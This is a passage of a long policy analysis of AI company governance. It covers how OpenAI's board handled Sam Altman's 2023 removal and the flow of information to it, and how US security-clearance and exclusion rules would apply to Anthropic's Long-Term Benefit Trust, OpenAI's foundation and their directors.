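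After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

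Most of this is compatible with the testimony. A director can lose trust in a chief executive who gives wrong answers about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale and the former directors disagree more over how serious such behaviour was. When OpenAI published the summary, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

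Outsiders cannot check WilmerHale's reasoning without the full report. Zilis testified that her biggest concern about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, but he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

### The 2023 breach and the Aschenbrenner memo

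Another episode from this period concerns security more directly. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

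Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a June 2024 interview that he had written a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or important research secrets. He said he first showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members.

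According to Aschenbrenner, the directors then pressed managers about security, and the company formally warned him for going to the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking information. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again.

OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. It also said that it had dealt with the messaging breach and told the board about it before he joined the company. He may therefore have been referring to a different incident, or one of the accounts may have the order of events wrong. No court has tested his account. If it is accurate, the directors got a useful warning only because an employee took a personal risk to send it.

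### How the directors gathered their evidence

The directors who removed Altman also relied on insiders. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition, he described a less organised process in which an outside director, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots after they had discussed his concerns.

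Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

These precautions seem to have kept the plan secret, but they left the evidence thin. In the memo, Sutskever repeated a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator. He had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo review, and he told OpenAI's lawyer that he did not know whether the model had gone through it. He had suggested in the memo that the directors could talk to particular employees,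 but he did not know whether they had.

Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. WilmerHale similarly found that the board had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

The directors had a reason to act quickly, because every extra interview would have made it more likely that Altman would hear of the plan and organise against it. But a board can investigate a chief executive without relying on one colleague's screenshots. It can hire its own lawyers, order the company to preserve its records and put the executive on leave while the lawyers work. This would have been less secret, but it would have given the directors evidence they could defend in public.

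### What secrecy cost the board

Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He said that when he warned them that announcing his removal in a blog post would cause chaos, they replied that it was too late to stop it. Microsoft reportedly learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

The directors did little to explain their decision. On the Sunday, they said in a statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they gave no example. Employees complained in their letter about the process the board had used to remove him. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and she pressed it for a fuller justification.

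But Murati probably knew more than most employees. Early that Monday, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Toner testified that Murati had "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. The staff therefore had a vague accusation from directors many of them barely knew, while the executive who had supplied much of the evidence was publicly supporting Altman.

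A detailed explanation might not have saved the board. Employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a high valuation, and many admired Altman. Murati also wanted him back, even though she knew the directors' reasons. But without one, the board lost its chance to persuade people less committed to Altman, and within days it could no longer use its legal power to choose the chief executive.

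### Would clearances have helped?

The ChatGPT launch, the ownership of the Startup Fund and the results of safety reviews were internal company matters. No public evidence suggests the government had classified any of them, so a clearance would have added nothing to a director's right to ask about them.

OpenAI's board in 2022 provides a rough test of whether a director's security background helps a board get information. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer who had sat on the House intelligence committee, was a director from 2021 until mid-2023. It is unclear whether he held an active clearance at the time, but few technology company directors can have had more experience with government secrets. If Toner and Zilis are right that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch, his background did not help the board learn of it in advance.

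Clearances could have been more useful for judging the threat from foreign spies. OpenAI's executives decided that the 2023 hacker was a private individual, while Aschenbrenner thought the company was underestimating foreign governments. If an agency had been willing, a cleared director might have received a classified briefing on which AI companies those governments were targeting, and could then have judged both opinions against better evidence. But someone inside the company would have had to tell the director about the breach or the memo first.

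Vetting can also check directors for conflicts of interest, and one example came up at the trial. Brockman testified that Zilis, who joined the board in 2020, did not disclose her relationship with Musk, and that he learned from news reports that Musk was the father of her twins. Some directors wanted her to leave, but Brockman and Altman persuaded them that she could keep her two roles separate. She resigned in 2023, around the time Musk started his own AI company.

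A government background check might have found this relationship but would not necessarily have treated it as a problem. Investigators look mainly for signs that someone might betray or mishandle government secrets, and a close tie to an American businessman is not obviously one. OpenAI needed to know whether a director was close to a potential competitor, and an annual conflict-of-interest check by the company would be a better way to find that out.

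A single crisis cannot show how often managers withhold information from boards, or whether better-informed directors would have made a better decision. The public knows far more about this case than about most boardroom disputes because a billionaire sued and the court made witnesses testify. Boards that get full information rarely attract such attention. OpenAI's published policies also barred military uses of its models in 2023, so the crisis did not test how its directors would handle classified work.

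### Secrecy rules as a reason to withhold information

In 2023, no secrecy law prevented Altman from sharing information with his board. OpenAI has since agreed to deploy its models for classified use, so its managers could now have a lawful reason to keep some information from directors. If a model behaved dangerously on a military network and the details were classified, a cleared employee would break the law by describing them to an uncleared director, even one on the committee responsible for safety.

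Giving some directors security clearances would reduce this problem. They could receive the details if they also had a need-to-know, although they could not pass them on to uncleared colleagues. They could also check whether a manager was right to cite secrecy. A board without a cleared member would have to take the manager's word, which Toner and McCauley say they could no longer do with Altman.

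The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but it does not stop a manager from exaggerating how much of a project is classified. It would be safer to require managers to tell the board when they are withholding something, as far as the law allows, and to give it an unclassified summary.

Secrecy within a company can have a similar effect without any classified information. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security against foreign spying, partly by limiting which employees could know about sensitive projects. This is a sensible response to the weaknesses Aschenbrenner described, but it also leaves fewer people able to warn the board. Murati, Sutskever and Aschenbrenner could each alert directors in 2023 because they knew enough about the company to see a problem.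 Stricter limits on access would make such warnings less likely unless directors had their own regular source of information.

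## Which trustees the US clearance rules would cover

If OpenAI or Anthropic needed a facility clearance, its chief executive and the chair of its board would have to hold personnel clearances. The company could probably exclude most other directors from classified information instead of having them cleared. The rules are much less clear about a trustee whose main power is to elect directors. They cover people with "direct or indirect authority" over a contractor's management, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether choosing a majority of the board counts as such authority. The agency overseeing the company would decide, and no agency is publicly known to have made that decision for an AI company.

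### When the rules apply

The contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations depend on access to classified information, not on how capable a company's AI models are.

"Access" in these rules means the ability and opportunity to learn classified information, so the rules can apply to workers who have no need to know any secrets but might see or overhear them. An AI company whose engineers repaired a model inside a secure military site could need a facility clearance even if the engineers never opened a classified document.

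The company would also need a sponsor, and many sponsored companies fail at the first attempt. According to *The Facility Clearance Process*, a briefing by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the agency receives nearly 2,300 sponsorship requests a year and rejects half of them, along with more than 70% of the document packages that companies submit. An AI company with an unusual governance structure would probably face questions.

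Under the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), a manual for the officials who run the system, the agency ends a company's facility clearance after 12 months without classified work if the company has no immediate prospect of more. Directors could therefore come under the rules when their company wins a classified contract and stop being covered some time after the work ends.

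The facility clearance requirements have at least one exception. The Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026), which reprints the Pentagon manual with additions, exempts contractors in a separate "enhanced security" programme for defence innovation. It is unclear whether any AI developer takes part.

### The officials who must hold clearances

Section 117.7 of the contractor rules (eCFR, *Procedures*) determines which of a company's leaders the government must consider. It begins with the three officials who must hold clearances: the senior management official, the security officer and the insider threat official. One employee can fill the last two roles.

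The senior management official cannot avoid vetting by handing the job to a subordinate. The official must stay fully informed about the company's classified operations, make decisions using classified threat reports, and remain accountable for how the facility is run.

An outside trustee is unlikely to hold any of these three positions, because the rules reserve them for employees. If the rules cover trustees at all, they do so through the next part of section 117.7.

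### "Direct or indirect authority"

The company must also list any other officials who hold a majority interest in it, or who have "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide" matters affecting its management, its operations or its classified work. These people and the first three officials are the company's key management personnel.

Being on the list does not automatically mean a background investigation, because the agency can let the company exclude these other officials instead. Whether a listed trustee needs a clearance is therefore a separate decision from whether they belong on the list.

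Being listed has some consequences even for people who are excluded. When a key manager changes, the company must report the change to the agency, including the new person's citizenship and whether they are cleared or excluded. The senior management official must also certify each year that the other key managers have been briefed on the company's inspection of its own security. That requirement makes no exception for excluded people, so a listed trustee might learn a little more about the company's security.

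### Board chairs, other directors and "trustees"

The Department of Defense manual requires officials to clear the chair of a corporation's board at the level of the facility clearance. If the chair rotates, they must also clear every director who could become chair, although only the current chair's investigation can delay the company's clearance. Directors who do not need access and could not harm the company's classified work are to be excluded.

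According to the DCSA briefing, a majority of directors must hold clearances if a corporation has no chair. The manual's section on corporations does not include this requirement, so it is probably the agency's working practice. The Air Force reissued the manual in March 2026 and left the rule about chairs unchanged.

Universities are a useful comparison because many, like the OpenAI Foundation, are nonprofits with outside boards. Officials must clear the chair of a university's board and anyone who could serve as temporary chair. If the board has delegated some of its duties to an executive committee, they must also clear that committee's chair.

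Some rules explicitly mention trustees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, has a parallel rule for organisations it clears. Its *Key personnel* (1997) lists "officers, directors, partners, regents, or trustees" among the people a board can exclude, and the Pentagon manual's model wording for exclusions is similar.

This shows that the title of trustee does not by itself exempt someone from the rules, but it is weak evidence that the rules cover Anthropic's trustees. These passages probably refer to trustees who govern the cleared organisation itself, as a university's trustees do. The contractor rules define a "governing board" to include a board of trustees, which supports this reading. Anthropic's trustees govern a separate trust, and the company has its own board of directors.

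### Parent organisations

The contractor rules define a parent as an entity that owns a majority of another entity's voting securities. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the agency considers a parent and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a facility clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

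The government-wide directive behind these rules, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), generally calls for the parent to qualify first. If the subsidiary will do all the classified work, however, the agency can exclude the parent instead. In Pentagon practice, this exception is the norm. Unless the parent has its own need for classified information, officials require the exclusion of that parent and every other parent above it.

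According to the DCSA briefing, an excluded parent must still submit its governing documents, details of its owners, a form about foreign interests, and a list of its own key managers with each person's citizenship. The agency could therefore learn who runs a controlling body without investigating any of those people.

### Applying the rules to Anthropic

If an agency sponsored Anthropic for a facility clearance, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would almost certainly be the senior management official and would need a personnel clearance.

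If Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board, she would need a clearance too. If the board had no chair, the agency's majority rule would require clearances for four of the seven directors. In October, loops listed only three directors whom the trust had not elected: the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi. Even if all three held clearances, at least one Class T director would need one.

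A Class T director belongs on the list of key managers, even though the trust elected them, because the board has direct authority over the company. A Class T director who did not chair the board could probably be excluded from access to classified information, but excluding a member of the board's safety and risk committee would be harder to justify. If the committee had to review how a model behaved on a classified network, its members would need access, and therefore clearances.

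Anthropic's closest equivalent to a parent may be the company through which its founders hold their special share, not the trust. That company could meet the definition if the agency counts votes on general shareholder matters, which the trust does not have. The agency might therefore exclude the founders' company as a parent and need another basis for dealing with the trust.

### Is electing a majority of the board "indirect authority"?

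A trustee who only elects directors is the hardest case. Under a broad reading, the trustee belongs on the list because they indirectly influence the company's decisions by choosing the directors, who can replace the chief executive and change the company's policies.

The government already treats the power to choose directors as important when assessing foreign control. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a foreign interest's ability to influence the election of even one board member can count towards a finding of foreign control, whether or not the foreign interest has used it. Under the DCSA briefing, officials reviewing a company's governing documents also look for control "whether exercised or not". It would be odd to ignore a body that fills four of seven board seats when influence over even one can matter.

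Under a narrow reading, only people with a role inside the company belong on the list. The contractor rules refer to the organisation's "officials", and the eCFR directive refers more narrowly to "entity employees" whom the agency identifies as having authority. Anthropic calls the trust "an independent body", and the trustees do not manage the company. The Department of Defense manual covers shareholders, but only if officials find that they are "exercising management authorities" over the facility. Voting occasionally for a director does not obviously meet that description.

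The comparison with foreign control can also support the narrow reading. That test expressly includes the power to elect directors, and its drafters could have done the same for key managers but did not.

The rules' treatment of majority owners is harder to interpret. They list people with a majority interest separately from people with direct or indirect authority. If electing a board were enough to give someone indirect authority, most majority owners would already qualify, and the separate mention would add little. That favours the narrow reading. But the government probably covers majority owners because they can usually choose the board, and Anthropic's trust has the same power without owning a majority of the company.

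The broad reading seems closer to the purpose of the rules, but the narrow reading fits their wording better. The employees' check on the trust applies to only one of the four seats, so it does not show which reading is right. The fact that a single trustee cannot elect anyone alone also does little to decide between them, because the rules plainly cover directors, and a single director cannot run the company alone either.

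The agency could avoid deciding whether each trustee is an official of Anthropic by treating the trust as an organisation. The Pentagon manual lets officials require the exclusion of "other business organizations" as well as parent organisations, so they could exclude the trust as a whole and ask for a list of its trustees.

### Applying the rules to OpenAI

If the sponsored organisation were OpenAI Group PBC, which the OpenAI Foundation controls, Altman would need a clearance as chief executive. Bret Taylor would also need a clearance if he chairs the company's board. Chairing the foundation would not by itself require him to have one, unless the agency decided to clear the foundation too.

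A person who sits on both boards, such as Nakasone, would be on the list as a director of the company. The company could probably exclude him if he did not need access. If it had him cleared instead, he might learn classified information at a company meeting that he could not share at a foundation meeting. Under the eCFR directive, a parent and its subsidiary can share classified information only if both organisations are eligible for it. This rule would restrict the foundation's Safety and Security Committee even if every member held a personal clearance.

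Kolter, who chairs that committee, is a director of the foundation but only an observer on the company's board. His committee's power to halt a release is a much better reason to put him on the company's list than his board seat, which carries no vote. Stopping a model that OpenAI had promised to a classified customer would directly affect the company's operations and perhaps its performance of a classified contract.

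Kolter therefore fits the words "influence or decide" better than Anthropic's trustees do, although he is an official of the foundation, not the company. If the agency treated the foundation as a parent, his name would probably appear on the foundation's list anyway. Officials might also compare him to the chair of a university's executive committee, who must hold a clearance, but the comparison is imperfect because Kolter's committee has a specific safety role and does not run the organisation on the board's behalf.

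The foundation may or may not meet the formal definition of a parent. It appoints all of the company's directors, but the definition requires owning a majority of voting securities, and whether the foundation qualifies could depend on how the agency counts its special rights. This may matter little in practice, since officials can also exclude other controlling organisations.

The agency would probably exclude OpenAI's foundation, because the company would be doing the classified work. If the foundation were cleared, it would need its own cleared senior manager, security officer and insider threat official, even though it is a charity with no classified contracts. The best argument for clearing it is that its committee may need classified evidence to judge whether a model is safe. An agency that wanted the committee to review military uses of OpenAI's models could accept this as a genuine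 need for access.

### How an agency would probably decide

A company proposes its own list of key managers, but the agency must agree to it. A contractor that is unsure what the rules mean can ask the agency for an interpretation. If the Department of Defense manual does not cover a company's structure, it requires officials to consult the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security before processing the clearance. The manual has instructions for partnerships, universities and freight forwarders, but none for a trust that holds one share and elects most of a company's board. The under secretary's office would therefore probably have to consider Anthropic's case.

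The agency would most likely ask for the trustees' names and require the company to exclude them from classified information. It normally treats parent companies and ordinary directors who do not need such information this way, and it would not have to settle what "indirect authority" means. The two readings may therefore differ less in practice than in theory. Still, under the broad reading the agency would know who the trustees were and would hear about changes, while under the narrow reading it might have no formal record of them as key managers.

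If trustees had to hold clearances, Anthropic could lose its classified contracts because one trustee failed a background check. Under the manual, the government must deny, suspend or revoke a company's clearance if it refuses or withdraws a clearance that a key manager must have. The company can prevent this only by immediately removing the person from their position and excluding them from classified information, and Anthropic's managers are not known to have the power to remove a trustee.

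## Excluding trustees from classified information by board resolution

An AI company could formally exclude its trustees from classified information. If the overseeing agency accepted the exclusion, the trustees would not have to go through the clearance process, and the company would no longer risk losing its facility clearance because one of them failed a background check.

The company's board must also state that the trustees' positions would not let them harm its classified work, which is hard to say truthfully of people who can replace most of the directors. Some universities have dealt with a similar problem by removing their excluded board members' authority over classified matters. An AI company could probably do the same, but its trustees might then have no way to check how the military uses its models.

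### How a board excludes someone

The company compares each official's powers with the rules and proposes whom to exclude. A government industrial security representative makes the final decision, according to the 2021 handbook of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The company then drafts a resolution, usually from a template. The handbook's template for directors lists the excluded people by name and title. It also requires the chair, the senior management official and the security officer to hold or apply for clearances, and their successors to apply as soon as they take office.

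The governing board adopts the resolution, and an officer certifies the text. The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the board to document the exclusion and give the agency a copy. None of the handbook's templates has a space for the excluded person's signature, so a board could apparently exclude a trustee who objected.

Board members can vote on their own exclusion. In July 2026, the University of California's board of regents excluded six of its members, and five of those six voted in favour, according to the university's *Resolution to Exclude Regents from Access to Federal Classified Information* (2026).

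The federal wording calls for each person's name and position, so a board may have to act again whenever its membership changes. Some boards have avoided this. The University of Illinois' *Approve Resolution for Security Clearance Exclusion of Trustees and Officers* (2013) lets two senior officers certify later changes on the board's behalf. The Montana Board of Regents' *Exclusion Resolution* (2026) covers future members automatically and lists one student regent as "To be determined". Automatic coverage would suit Anthropic, whose trustees serve one-year terms and sometimes leave sooner.

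### Partial, temporary and organisation-wide exclusion

A board can limit an exclusion to information above a stated level. If a company had a Top Secret facility clearance and one director had a Secret personal clearance, the board could exclude that director from Top Secret information alone. The board would then have to affirm only that the director could not harm the company's Top Secret contracts.

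Temporary exclusion covers people who are waiting for a clearance. In the *Temporary Exclusion Resolution*, a government sample archived in 2016, one of the company's key managers signs the exclusion statement, which lasts until the government decides on the application. The current federal rule has no separate wording for temporary exclusion, but the practice continues. When Janet Reilly became chair of the University of California's regents in 2024, the board excluded her until she received a clearance. The minutes of the university's *Governance Committee* (2024) describe this as a standard resolution and show that Reilly abstained from the committee's vote.

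Two boards must act to exclude a whole parent organisation. The parent's board resolves that its officers and directors, "as such", will not have access, and the subsidiary's board acknowledges this. The words "as such" limit the exclusion to a person's role at the parent. If the OpenAI Foundation excluded itself in this way, Paul Nakasone would lose access as a foundation director but could probably still have it as a director of the company.

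The parent must also promise to report changes that could affect the subsidiary's clearance. In DCSA's template, the parent declares that the subsidiary has "full authority to act completely independent" of it in everything related to performing classified contracts.

### Would trustees need classified information?

Under the federal wording, excluded people "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" classified information disclosed to the company. An AI company could easily keep most of this promise because it controls its own documents and networks and its outside trustees do not work alongside its cleared engineers.

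The claim that trustees "will not require" the information is more doubtful. They can choose good directors without knowing military secrets, but Anthropic says they also advise the board and leadership on how to reduce AI's risks. If a serious risk arose on a military network, good advice might depend on classified facts.

The exclusion would apply only to classified information disclosed to that company. Chris Stubbs, the Anthropic trustee who belongs to the JASON advisory group, could still receive government secrets through JASON if he has a clearance. The exclusion also would not stop a trustee from seeing sensitive company information, such as test results or security weaknesses.

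### What "adversely affect" means

The board must also affirm that an excluded person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. Because the test is about the power a position gives, a trustee with excellent judgement and no wish to interfere could still fail it.

DCSA's template for directors has milder wording than the Code of Federal Regulations. Its phrase that excluded people "shall not affect adversely" the company's policies reads more like a promise about their behaviour. The regulation is the safer guide, and the 2026 resolutions in California and Montana follow its wording closely.

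Read literally, the test would let a company exclude hardly any directors, because a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive or cancel a contract. In practice, DCSA's handbook treats most directors other than the chair as excludable. One explanation is that a single director cannot change policy, but this is less convincing when a resolution excludes enough directors to form a majority.

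The way the Department of Defense treats parent companies is better evidence for a lenient reading. A parent that owns all of a company's shares can replace its whole board, yet the department normally excludes such parents from classified information. The handbook also describes electing and removing directors as an ordinary right of shareholders, who do not usually need clearances. It makes an exception for shareholders with "significant control or authority" over the company, and an official could reasonably put Anthropic's trust in that category.

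The meaning of "adverse effect" is also unclear. Suppose Anthropic's trustees learned that the military was using the company's models for mass surveillance, and they elected new directors who ended the contract. The trustees might believe they had carried out the company's mission, but the Department of War would have lost a service it relied on. The government has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use, so officials could well regard the trustees' action as adverse.

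### How universities have excluded their boards

The University of California once took the strict view that its regents needed clearances. They helped oversee the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratories, which the university ran with partners. The university's *2010 Annual Refresher Briefing* (2010) cited the regents' "potential impact on security policies and practices" as the reason for the clearances.

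In March 2012, the University of California adopted a policy that denied classified information to any regent or senior officer who did not yet have a clearance. The policy, which appears in the university's *Committee on Oversight of the Department of Energy Laboratories* (2012), also barred them from any decision about protecting classified information. The committee's chair later explained that new regents could decide for themselves whether to apply for a clearance, according to the university.

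Resolutions under this policy stated that, "as a consequence of this Resolution", the excluded person's position would not let them harm classified work. The University of California used these words in November 2012 to exclude its provost and a faculty representative, and again to exclude Reilly. On its own, the reasoning is circular, because a regent who cannot read a contract can still have power over it. The ban on taking part in security decisions makes the claim more credible, but an excluded regent could still help choose the university's president.

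The University of California's *Regents Policy 1600* (2012), last amended in 2017, covers the governor, the lieutenant governor, the board's chair, the university's president and a few other officers. It no longer lists ordinary regents, so it is unclear why the board excluded six of them in 2026.

The University of Michigan's board went further and gave all its authority over classified information to a separate committee. *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access To, Management, Handling, and Protection* (Hu, 2019) proposed that the committee consist of the president, one regent and three officials, all with Secret clearances. The board excluded every other regent, but those regents could still vote on federal contracts whose documents did not themselves contain classified information, and could receive unclassified briefings.

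In 2026, government officials wanted more of the board's leaders to hold clearances. The University of Michigan's *Report of Emergency Action Taken* (2026) shows that in April, facing a deadline, the regents made their chair the senior management official and required the committee's members to hold Top Secret clearances. A month later, the university's research chief asked them to adopt the *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access to, Management, Handling, and Protection* (2026), which would return that role to the president and add the board's chair and vice chair to the cleared committee. He described the change as a "definitive direction" from DCSA's Detroit office. It is unclear whether the regents approved the resolution, but the episode shows that a board cannot assume the agency will keep accepting the same exclusions.

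Two other universities have left one member of the board eligible for access. In 2013, Illinois named a trustee it had not excluded as one of its senior management officials. The Cavalier Daily (2025) reported that the head of the University of Virginia's board was seeking a clearance when the board voted to exclude other members.

The Montana Board of Regents' resolution, dated 9 July 2026, would exclude everyone on the board from classified information, including its chair and the state's governor. It describes the board as having "full authority and control" over the state's universities, but also affirms that no member's position would let them adversely affect classified contracts. The board explains that University of Montana officials will hold the necessary clearances.

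Montana's resolution would be the best precedent for excluding AI companies' trustees from classified information if DCSA accepted it. It is unclear whether the agency did, and the Department of Defense manual generally requires the chair of a university's board to hold a clearance.

### Research nonprofits and the limits of the comparison

Nonprofits that do research for the government might be a closer match for AI companies, because classified work can be a large part of what they do. But no exclusion resolution is publicly available from RAND or MITRE, two of the best known.

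Some trustees may not need to be excluded. RAND (2026) announced three new trustees in April, including the national security and technology leader Victoria Coleman and the nuclear security expert Lisa Gordon-Hagerty. People with such backgrounds may already hold clearances, although RAND's announcement does not establish that these two do.

The board of the Aerospace Corporation, another research nonprofit, directly controls management. The trustees elect its officers, set policy for its federally funded research centre and supervise the organisation, according to the corporation's *Board of Trustees*.

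University regents and the trustees of these nonprofits are more like the OpenAI Foundation's directors than like Anthropic's trustees, who cannot set policy or dismiss an executive. If a board with full control over a university can truthfully make the required statement, Anthropic's trustees should be able to do so more easily.

But a university can separate classified work from its other business more easily than an AI company can. Michigan wanted its clearance in 2019 for two engineering projects, and it expected to publish the results. An AI company may sell versions of one model to both the public and the military, so a decision about the model's safety could affect both. Excluding a regent from a few projects therefore probably reduces oversight less than excluding an AI trustee would.

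### Could AI companies truthfully make the statement?

Anthropic could make the statement more easily if its trustees first agreed to take no part in decisions about classified contracts. They would keep their power to elect directors, as an excluded parent company does. Without such an agreement, the company would rely on a generous reading of the rule.

Even under the agreement, trustees could replace directors because they disliked a classified contract, without formally taking part in a decision about it. A promise not to do this would make the statement more accurate but also weaken the trust's main power.

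In either case, the company would be wise to tell the agency exactly what the trustees can do. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and using a government template might not be a defence.

Excluding trustees would be harder for OpenAI, because its foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. The foundation could not easily declare the company "completely independent" on classified contracts while keeping the power to stop a model that a classified customer was waiting for. It could give up that power for classified releases, but this might violate its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Giving the committee's members security clearances would avoid the conflict.

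### Directors' rights and duties under Delaware law

Delaware gives directors a broad right to inspect company records, but state law cannot authorise disclosures that federal secrecy law forbids, so an excluded director could demand the unclassified parts of a contract but not its classified annex.

Delaware courts accept some limits on what directors can see. In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, the Court of Chancery recognised that a board can openly form a special committee and keep the committee's legal advice from other directors. Excluding a director from classified information is similar in that the board decides openly and the director knows about it.

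Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. The Court of Chancery explained in *In re Caremark* (1996) that they must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. Directors rarely lose cases over this duty, because a claimant must usually show that they made no real attempt to create a system or consciously ignored the information it provided.

The duty is strictest where a failure could be most dangerous. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of an ice cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the claimant had plausibly alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

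No publicly known Delaware case applies this duty to directors whom a board has excluded from classified information. Exclusion alone probably would not breach it, since federal rules allow exclusion and Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and committees. A board that arranged no reports at all about a large military deployment would have a weaker defense. If only managers had clearances, the directors would depend for information on the people they were supposed to supervise, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

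Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law protects its directors' decisions about how to balance its mission against stockholders' returns if those decisions are informed, disinterested and not plainly unreasonable. A director who knew little about how the military would use a model might find it harder to show that their decision to approve the contract was informed.

The duty to monitor applies to directors, so it would not fall on Anthropic's trustees. The trustees would still depend on how well the directors performed it, since their main response when something goes wrong is to replace directors.

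### What an excluded trustee could still learn

A trustee excluded from classified information could still study the unclassified business around a secret project. The exclusion would not prevent the company from sharing information about that business with trustees, though no law would require it to share all of it.

Budgets could show how much the company depended on classified work. If military revenue had doubled in a year, a trustee might ask whether managers could still afford to refuse a harmful request. A trustee could also compare spending on the military deployment with spending on making it safe. Some figures might be unavailable, because officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive.

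A trustee could look for warning signs in staffing by asking how many safety researchers were working on a classified deployment, whether they could object to a use of the model, and how many had left. Several sudden resignations would suggest a problem even if the researchers could not say why they left.

Release decisions would probably be the trustees' most useful source of information. Before a model reached a classified network, trustees could ask which tests it had passed, whether the military version refused fewer requests than the public one, and who had approved the differences. The answers would often be sensitive for the company but unclassified, and would help trustees judge whether the company had prepared carefully.

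After deployment, an excluded trustee would know much less. The trustee might be able to read a contract clause forbidding mass surveillance, but checking whether the military had obeyed it could require classified records. Even the fact that an incident had occurred might be secret. Michigan's 2019 resolution offers a partial remedy by expressly allowing unclassified briefings for excluded regents, but someone with a clearance would still have to decide what to include.

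### Anthropic's board if every Class T director were excluded

Suppose Anthropic sought a facility clearance and decided to exclude all its trustees and every director they elect. The table uses the membership from October, when loops listed the directors.

| Group | Seats | Members in October 2026 | Access to classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 | Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Chris Stubbs; one vacancy | None |
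| Class T directors | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one vacancy | None |
| Other directors | 3 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi | Dario Amodei would need a clearance, and Daniela Amodei probably would too; Razavi could hold one or be excluded |

The exclusions would cover nine seats, which seven people held in October. At most three of the company's seven directors could then know about its classified work, and the trust would have chosen none of them.

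The number of directors with access could easily be two. Under DCSA's handbook, a company's president and chief executive typically must both be cleared, so Daniela Amodei would probably need a clearance whether or not she chaired the board. The company could exclude Razavi unless she were the chair. If it did, the only directors with access would be two siblings who co-founded the company and help run it.

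Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Liddell and Narasimhan, would be excluded. If one of Anthropic's models behaved dangerously on a military network, the Amodeis could pause the deployment or decide that the problem was minor, and no director from outside management could check their judgement.

The Class T directors would still have four of the seven votes once the vacancy was filled. They could refuse to renew a contract until managers gave them a satisfactory unclassified account of it. This would give them real influence, but they might end a safe project or approve a dangerous one for lack of evidence.

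The directors chosen by the trust could also vote against their own exclusion. With all four of their seats filled, the other three directors would need at least one of their votes to pass the resolution. The trustees have no vote on the company's board, but they could replace directors who supported an exclusion the trustees opposed. Anthropic therefore probably could not keep such an arrangement for long unless the trust accepted it.

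DCSA's rules might also make the arrangement impossible. A Class T director who chaired the board would need a clearance. If the board had no chair and DCSA required clearances for a majority of directors, at least one Class T director would need one.

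## Trustees who are not US citizens

No known law stops a foreign national from joining Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But a foreign trustee could not ordinarily hold a US security clearance, and a foreign majority on either body could make the company ineligible for classified work. One foreign trustee among five would probably require little more than paperwork. Separately, export controls can restrict unclassified technology, although no rule now in force applies specifically to AI model weights.

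### Limited access for non-citizens

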